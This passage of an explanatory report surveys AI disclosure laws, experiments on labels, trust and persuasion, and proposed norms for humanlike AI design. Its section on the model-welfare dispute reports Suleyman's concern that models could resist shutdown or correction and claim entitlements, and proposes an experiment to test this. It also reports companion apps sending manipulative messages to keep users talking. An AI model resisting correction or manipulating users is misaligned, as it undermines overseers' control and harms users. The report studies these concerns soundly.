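California's law is weaker for adults than New York's because of its "reasonable person" test, which Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes. If an app's name and advertising make it plain that the companion is an AI, the company may not have to tell adult users in California, but it still must in New York.

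Some states also regulate how chatbots behave. Washington and Oregon restrict manipulative techniques for keeping users engaged, but California's SB 243 does not. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). That rule targets false claims of expertise, which may influence patients more than false claims to be human.

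Ordinary customer service falls largely outside the companion laws, and California's expressly exempts it. A few states have broader rules. Maine requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is not human if it might otherwise mislead consumers into thinking it is. Utah requires businesses to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI. A bank that uses the same talking avatar everywhere would therefore have to tell customers in the EU that the avatar is an AI, but in Utah it might have to do so only when asked.

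California has a separate AI Transparency Act for synthetic media. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as its compliance date. Large providers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but they only have to offer users the option of a visible mark, which someone who wants to deceive people is unlikely to choose.

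### China

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require services that generate realistic synthetic voices, faces or scenes to add a label that people can see or hear, and to put information about the content's origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for both and warn viewers about content that appears to be synthetic. A service can leave out the label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but the service must keep a record.

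In December 2025 China's internet regulator published a consultation draft of rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require companies to make clear that users are interacting with an AI and to remind them with a pop-up when they first use the service, log in again or show signs of excessive dependence. Another reminder would suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also prohibit companies from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make them addicted. The final rules may differ.

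### Disclosure can make people leave

The best-known test of disclosure is *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), an experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from people or from a chatbot. When the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers ended these calls sooner and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

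The effect was smaller if the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot later in the call. Companies therefore have a clear incentive to delay disclosure, but the EU's timing rule forbids the delay.

The fall in purchases shows that disclosure can greatly change behaviour, but not that it corrected over-trust. As with the truck drivers, refusing helped only people for whom the offer was bad. To correct trust, a notice would have to make people reject bad offers more often than good ones.

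A notice that makes people more suspicious of all advice can reduce over-reliance and still leave them worse off. Users of the invented adviser with the friendly face accept 76 of 80 right recommendations and 14 of 20 wrong ones. If a notice made them reject a tenth of the advice they would otherwise have accepted, whether right or wrong, over-reliance would fall from 70% to 63%, but correct final answers would also fall, from 82 to about 76.

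In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The label changed people's general willingness to believe headlines (bias) more than their ability to tell true headlines from false ones (sensitivity).

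### Feeling close to a labelled AI

Disclosure also makes people feel less close to a chatbot, though the effect is modest. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 492 students exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. Some discussed light topics and others more personal ones, such as their most treasured memory. They believed the exchange was live, but human students had written some of the partner's replies in advance, and Google's language model PaLM 2 had written the rest in the role of invented students.

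When participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to that partner after reading the AI's replies to personal questions than after reading human replies (4.48 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale). The AI's replies also revealed more about the supposed writer, which may explain the difference. Closeness did not differ significantly when the topics were light.

The researchers then told another group that their partner was an AI. This was true for some and false for others, so human and AI replies each appeared under both labels. Average closeness after personal conversations was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, an effect of about d = 0.25. Closeness still rose by about one point during conversations with a partner labelled as an AI, compared with 1.2 points for a partner labelled as human.

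According to the study's subtitle, the AI did better than humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that AI and human replies both scored roughly 3.7 under the AI label. However, the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the apparent change could be due to chance. The evidence that an AI label reduces closeness in general is stronger than the evidence that it removes the AI's advantage.

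The label may also have had a larger effect than it would in real use, where a chatbot could be warm without inventing personal memories. The AI's replies described the lives of invented students, and a personal memory may sound insincere when you know your partner is a machine.

Kleinert and colleagues planned to measure trust with a money game, but dropped the analysis because nearly half of the participants gave the maximum amount. Their results are therefore about closeness, and don't show whether the label made anyone less willing to rely on their partner.

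### Labels and persuasion

Once people read or listen to a message, telling them an AI produced it may hardly change its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although over 90% of the people who saw a label believed it.

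Gallegos' result differs from that of Luo's sales calls, but the two are compatible. Luo's customers could hang up as soon as the chatbot identified itself, so many never heard much of the offer. Gallegos' participants were taking a survey and were shown the argument. Kleinert's results also fit this explanation, because people who thought they were writing to an AI wrote shorter answers (182 words on average, against 198). A label may therefore discourage people from engaging with a machine more than it protects those who do.

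Other differences could explain the contrast. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset any distrust of machines, and people had far more experience with chatbots in 2025 than in 2019. An experiment that let people stop reading whenever they liked would help separate these explanations.

A deepfake video may still influence people after they are told it is fake. In three experiments published as *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence but didn't eliminate it. Some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty.

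This is a clearer failure than the one in Gallegos' experiment, because a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt and people who know it is fabricated should ignore it. People who accept an argument labelled as AI-written aren't necessarily making a mistake, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

These results suggest that a label can correct people's beliefs about what they are dealing with while leaving much of their response to its content unchanged. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed people's political views more than elite debaters did, apparently because they supplied more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A label disclosing that a speaker is an AI does not limit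 how much information it supplies.

A machine's humanlike manner may also still have some effect after disclosure, as the filler words did with the Chinese truck drivers. A company can therefore obey a disclosure law and use a more human voice to keep some of the people the notice would have put off.

The experiments on humanlike cues support the same conclusion, because participants in most of them already knew they were dealing with a machine. Holbrook's drone operators deferred to an adviser they knew was a robot, and people followed ChatGPT's moral advice even when they knew its source. Disclosure can't fully remedy this kind of over-trust, since these people already had the information a notice would give.

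Disclosure is still a direct remedy for mistaken identity. If people on a one-minute video call can't reliably tell that Griffin is an avatar, a truthful announcement at the start would inform nearly all of them, although fraudsters won't make one.

### Notices, reminders and marks in the media

Companies can tell users once, at the start, that a system is an AI, repeat the disclosure during use, or mark the content itself. The evidence differs by method, and most of the experiments above tested a single notice or label.

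The European Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most situations. It does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a warning tone on its own. The system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that they are confused.

The death of the man in New Jersey shows why that last requirement matters. Reuters reported that his chat with "Big sis Billie" began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. One case can't show how often notices fail, but a notice that appears only once is weak protection against a chatbot that later contradicts it, as this one did.

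Repeated reminders could help people who forget or become confused. The Commission recommends them for riskier uses, such as AI companions and health or financial advice, but warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists US state rules that range from hourly reminders for minors to one every three hours, and some states require reminders only for minors.

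These intervals don't seem to be based on experiments that compared them. Reminders at these intervals also miss many users. Participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial used a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day for three weeks, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder, however attached they became. They would have seen New York's notice at the start of a conversation.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue, in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, that reminders might do harm. Most people who turn to a companion chatbot already know it is a machine, and some confide in it for that reason. Reminding a distressed person that their only confidant isn't human could make them feel more alone. This argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it in a trial. A company could randomly assign users to different reminder schedules and measure their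 distress, their dependence and whether they follow bad advice.

Unlike a notice at the start, a mark in the media itself can stay with a clip when someone shares it. Viewers can learn from a visible mark what they are looking at, but the experiments on headlines and false confessions suggest that it will also make them doubt some true content and won't stop some false content from influencing them. A hidden mark is no help to viewers until software reads it and displays a warning. It may be more useful to platforms, journalists and investigators.

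Labels could also make unlabeled fakes more convincing. Suppose ten clips in 1,000 are fake and honest companies label eight of them. The remaining two are more likely to come from people who want to deceive, and viewers who have learned to expect a label on synthetic video may trust those two more than if no clips were labeled.

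## Proposed design norms and the evidence for each

Disclosure laws largely leave companies to decide how an AI system looks, sounds and talks. The people who make these decisions say they have little guidance. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues ran seven focus groups in late 2023 with 30 American tech workers, from engineers to public relations staff. One engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines for a humanlike AI when being human is itself so hard to define.

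The workers described six hazards: misplaced trust, convincing fakes, extra work, worse service and social contact, users who know little about AI, and lost jobs. The hazards they noticed depended on their work. Policy staff made 27 of the 35 remarks about fraud and abuse, and one had left a job because she couldn't keep up with AI-generated identity documents. Díaz and colleagues note that engineers usually write the tests for AI systems, so a company may not test for a hazard that its fraud team sees every day. Only four of the 30 workers trained models, and the discussions are three years old, so they show what worried people in the industry, not how common each harm is.

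### Avatars that pass for people

In a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw them. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that would identify AI output, and he wanted AI companies to be liable for any misuse of their products. He feared that whoever controlled such systems would manipulate voters so much that the voters' consent would mean little.

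Anil Seth made a similar argument in Nautilus in October 2026, after Tavus announced Griffin. He accepted that some humanlike behaviour is hard to avoid and may help, but he couldn't think of a legitimate use for an avatar that people can't distinguish from a real person.

The best objection is that very realistic avatars and voices could be useful in training, care and communication. A medical student practising how to deliver a cancer diagnosis may learn more from a simulated patient who reacts convincingly. In 2024 the US congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in an AI copy of her own voice. But neither use requires deception, because the student knows the patient is simulated and Wexton's colleagues knew she had chosen the words. A ban on building realistic imitations might prevent both uses, but a ban on deceiving people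 would allow them.

Deception is harder to prevent in care settings. A person with dementia who talks to a lifelike companion every day may forget within minutes that it is an AI, however often it tells them. Its realism can therefore deceive them even if the company is honest.

The evidence supports the narrower norm against deception. People often fail to recognise synthetic faces and voices, and the Arup fraud shows how much this can cost. Nobody has tested Dennett's prediction about democracy, and a ban would address only part of the danger he describes. In Gallegos' experiment, AI-written arguments were about as persuasive when people knew an AI had written them as when they didn't, so a government or company could still influence voters with a system that nobody mistook for a person.

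### Machines that look and sound artificial

A less drastic proposal would let companies use faces and voices that are recognisably artificial. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests clearly artificial images and voices that don't perfectly reproduce human speech. In 2025, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier proposed in IEEE Spectrum that all talking AIs use a ring modulator, which multiplies the voice signal by a steady tone to produce a buzz, the same effect used for the Daleks in *Doctor Who*.

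An artificial tone also informs people who join a call partway through or forget the notice given at the start. The main objections are that it could make speech harder to follow, especially for people with hearing loss, and that fraudsters would leave it out.

Advocates also hope that artificial voices will reduce over-trust. LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) reports Anuschka Schmitt's view that people overestimate a system's abilities more when its voice is more lifelike. Her team based this on earlier research and real cases. Experiments that changed only a machine's appearance offer less support. The students in Carter's experiment trusted a realistic robot no more than a camera lens, and Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the effect of appearance on trust was small and uncertain. A stylised face would therefore probably do little to stop people following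 bad advice. The effect of a deliberately artificial voice on reliance is untested.

A robot icon may not counteract warm language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was clearly labelled as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Teaching people how an assistant works doesn't necessarily make it seem less human either. The same review reports that after a week of programming workshops, students thought Amazon's Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it.

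The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested that chatbots could regularly prompt users to adjust the chatbot's personality settings, as in a role-playing game, or periodically break character. Either might remind people that a company made up the character, but the effect on reliance also needs testing.

### Less human likeness where more is at stake

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also recommends that a system be no more humanlike than its task requires. A friendly character in a recipe app can do little harm, but a patient might take the same friendliness as a sign of medical skill. Others propose matching human likeness to competence, so that a system doesn't seem more capable than it is.

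These two proposals can conflict. A highly accurate medical system is competent enough to justify a persuasive voice, but the stakes are high because one of its rare errors could kill someone.

General-purpose assistants also pose a practical problem, because someone may ask about soup and then mention chest pain. A company can't easily change the assistant's face mid-conversation, but it could make the assistant's language plainer and stop the small talk.

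The evidence mostly supports the part of this norm that allows humanlike features in low-risk settings. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect on trust and concluded that companies have room to use such features there. The evidence for stricter limits when the stakes are higher is indirect. In de Visser's experiments, human likeness protected trust most when people were uncertain, as patients often are. None of the experiments on humanlike cues both varied the stakes and gave people wrong advice.

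The evidence on children is mixed. In Vollmer's study, seven- to nine-year-olds gave in to robots when adults didn't, but in the pooled studies children trusted the competence of more humanlike robots slightly less. Stricter rules for children are therefore precautionary, but reasonable because children are less able to protect themselves.

For companion chatbots, the case for regulating conduct is stronger than the case for regulating appearance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an observational study of 1,131 Character.AI users that linked using the chatbot for companionship to lower well-being, but unhappy people may seek more company. The same review describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who found that companion apps sent manipulative messages to keep users talking after they had said goodbye. One app, Flourish, did not, so companies can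 offer a companion without this tactic. A rule against the tactic wouldn't need to limit how human a chatbot looks.

### Appearance and moral status

*The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes that an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. A simple program with a cute face could lead a parent to spend money on it instead of on a child's dental care. Conversely, a system that wants to live and has all the other interests of an adult human might communicate only through a bland text box. A user deleting it would see only "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N".

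Experts disagree about which systems, if any, have moral status, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designs should reflect this uncertainty. A chatbot could explain why nobody knows whether it matters morally, and systems more likely to matter could have more features such as faces and voices. The second suggestion is hard to apply, because nobody can say which of these features would suit a system with a 5% chance of being sentient. A human face could also mislead people about a system that can be restored from a backup, since deleting one copy might be nothing like a death.

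They also warn against changing the AI to fit its appearance. If players of a violent video game wrongly believe that its characters suffer, the designers shouldn't fix the mismatch by making characters that actually suffer.

Ladak and colleagues' experiment with descriptions of artificial beings supports the premise that appearance affects moral concern. Schwitzgebel and Sebo worry that a label would correct people's beliefs without changing their feelings. Oudah and colleagues' games give some reason to doubt this, because the bot's picture made no significant difference once people had read what it could feel.

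Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warns in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) that systems that merely seem conscious are coming. As a remedy, he proposes that every AI system be as useful as possible "while minimizing markers of consciousness" and never claim to suffer or to want autonomy (extract in Willison, 2025).

Designers may find it hard to decide which humanlike features to remove. Francesca Rossi of IBM likes the idea of removing phrases such as "I feel", but says that natural language, memory and empathy are each useful, and that AI seems conscious when it combines them. Small changes may not be enough. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, a robot emoji and a colder manner made the chatbot seem less human, but not significantly less conscious.

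If no current AI has moral status, the two policies require much the same designs. They differ if a future system can suffer, because Suleyman's rule would keep it from saying so. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a similar case, in which a company trains sentient assistants to seem happy about working 168 hours a week.

### The dispute over model welfare

In September 2026 Suleyman shifted his focus from how AI systems appear to users to what companies teach them about themselves. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) criticises the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. He argues that a model trained to think it may be conscious could act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that humans might then be unable to control it. In *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*,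 Dastin (2026) reports that Suleyman said he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely.

On 8 October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases, and not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Suleyman renewed his criticism around the start of December. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he said Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures.

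Suleyman's argument about control applies to training and is much weaker against a rule for users. Anthropic could forbid users from being cruel to Claude without telling Claude anything about its moral status. The ban might be worthwhile even if Claude feels nothing, because people who get used to tormenting something lifelike might become more callous towards humans and animals. Schwitzgebel and Sebo attribute this idea to Kate Darling and, before her, Kant, but say it needs testing.

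The claim about control could also be tested. A company could train two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and compare how often each resists shutdown or correction. Suleyman's essay gives a plausible reason for concern, but this comparison would show whether the passages have the effect he fears. It wouldn't show whether Claude is conscious, so even a clear result might not end the dispute.

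### Consent and borrowed credibility

Legislators and performers' unions want companies to get informed consent before they copy a real person's appearance or voice. Many would add that the person should be able to withdraw consent later, since an actor can't foresee everything a replica will say. The usual objection is the cost to a company that builds a product around one voice and then loses the right to use it without warning. A notice period would reduce that risk.

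Requiring consent is well justified as protection for the person copied, and this justification doesn't depend on experiments. But consent doesn't stop people from trusting an AI system too much because it has a famous person's face.

Under a stricter norm, designers would have to establish what the person being imitated has agreed to. In Nautilus, Seth describes a company that proposed to preserve the testimony of Holocaust survivors by recording long interviews and playing the relevant clip when a pupil asked a question. If no clip fitted, AI would generate an answer in the survivor's likeness. The survivor vouches for every word of the clips but agreed at most to the idea of generated answers. After the survivor's death, nobody can ask whether they would have given those answers.

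The same distinction could apply to living celebrities. An actor who reads and approves a script about sunscreen takes some responsibility for it, so viewers have a reason to give it weight. If her replica generates its own medical answers, they carry her credibility even though she has never seen them. When replicas give advice on health or money, companies could therefore limit them to approved scripts. This would be a precaution, because nobody has tested whether viewers respond differently to replicas that follow a script and replicas that generate their own answers.

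### Feedback, uncertainty and deciding first

Companies can also try to change how much people rely on an AI without changing its appearance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of feedback. In the first of its four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students saw the correct answer after each one.

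In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student. 95% of students switched to its answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. The researchers had picked a question each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. So feedback made a large difference, but many students still followed an assistant that they knew had been wrong every time.

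Feedback can also lead people to trust a wrong answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant was wrong about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. After four correct answers, it persuaded 23 of 24 students to abandon a correct answer. A good record justifies trust only while the system stays as reliable as it was, and a software update or a harder question can make it less reliable.

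Without feedback, people hardly learned whether an assistant was helpful. Across the experiments, those who got feedback adopted a helpful assistant's answer 67% of the time and an unhelpful assistant's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The instructions in the first experiment had warned students that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically, so a general warning is not enough.

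The main objection to relying on feedback is that people can seldom check real advice against a known right answer. As Jones and colleagues note, people usually ask about things they don't know, and the results of advice on diet or careers may arrive years later or have many other causes.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can use an AI's advice, and it can be used even when the correct answer isn't known. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, people liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited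 most, so a company that uses them might lose customers while doing little for those who most need help.

This result means that most studies of reliance, including Holbrook's, may underestimate how much people rely on a product that shows its advice straight away. These studies ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing.

A system can also say when it is unsure. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) with 404 people who answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results complicate proposals to remove "I" from AI speech, since "I'm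 not sure" may be useful even if "I feel" is misleading.

Such warnings help only if they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cautions that a model's stated confidence isn't a calibrated estimate. Still, the warnings don't have to be perfect like those of Carter's ship-spotting system. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. About 30% of the doubtful answers would be wrong, compared with about 1% of the others, so a caller would know when to check.

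These have the most direct experimental support of all the proposals, because the experiments measured what people did with wrong advice. But the studies by Jones, Buçinca and Kim tested text, so it is not yet known whether the same techniques work as well when a warm voice gives the advice.

### One standard or many

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that rules on humanlike design should vary with culture. They cite the contrast between Brazil and Japan, and differences between countries in how human the same chatbot seemed to people. Its average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

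That difference is real, but it is a poor guide to individuals because ratings varied widely within each group. A random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second only about two times in three. Some of the gap may come from people in different countries using rating scales differently. Judging by the published figures, ratings also rose with age until the late forties and then fell, so a rule based on nationality would miss differences within every country.

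The case for a common standard is also political. If rules follow local taste, companies may offer the least protection where regulators are weakest and justify this as cultural sensitivity. A sensible compromise would be to require AI systems everywhere to be honest about being AI, and to test names, tone and informality locally. The evidence is strong enough to justify local tests, but not different rules for Brazil and Japan.

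### What developers require

AI companies' own policies deal mainly with identity and emotional claims. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution allows a business to give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI has required developers who use its text-to-speech service to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated. Joanne Jang, who then led model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that ChatGPT should be warm without trying to form emotional bonds, and that giving it a fictional backstory or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. None of these rules requires a company to measure how often its users accept wrong answers.

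### A voice assistant for health advice

The table shows how the norms would apply to a company's main choices in designing a telephone assistant that tells callers whether a symptom needs a doctor.

| Design choice | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It says it is an AI at the start, and again if the caller asks or seems confused | Callers may not hear the difference | Evidence-based as a way to prevent mistaken identity, not over-reliance |
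| Its voice is clear but slightly synthetic | The sound reminds callers who forget | Precautionary |
| It doesn't use a famous person's voice | A famous identity made customers forgive errors | Evidence-based, though the studies measured impressions |
| It never claims feelings or a medical career | Callers could mistake these claims for reasons to trust it | Precautionary |
| Except in emergencies, it asks what the caller plans to do before advising | Deciding first reduced over-reliance | Evidence-based, from a task about meals |
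| It says "I'm not sure" when testing shows that such answers are often wrong | Doubt in the right places helped people reject errors | Evidence-based, if the warnings are accurate |
| With permission, it later tells the caller whether its advice matched the doctor's diagnosis | People learned how far to trust an assistant only with feedback | Evidence-based in quizzes, untested in medicine |
| It sends the advice and its sources in writing | The caller can check them | Precautionary |

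A caller says a mole on her back has changed shape. The assistant, which has already told her it is an AI, asks what she was planning to do, and she says she would wait a few months. It tells her to see a doctor this week, adds that it can't be sure what the mole is from a description, and texts her the signs doctors look for. If a caller describes crushing chest pain, the assistant skips the question about plans and tells the caller to call an ambulance.

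The company could test the voice by giving volunteers invented cases in which some of the advice is wrong, though it shouldn't try this on real patients. If the volunteers judged the advice as well with a fully natural voice as with a synthetic one, the company would have little reason to keep the synthetic tone for people who already know they are talking to an AI.
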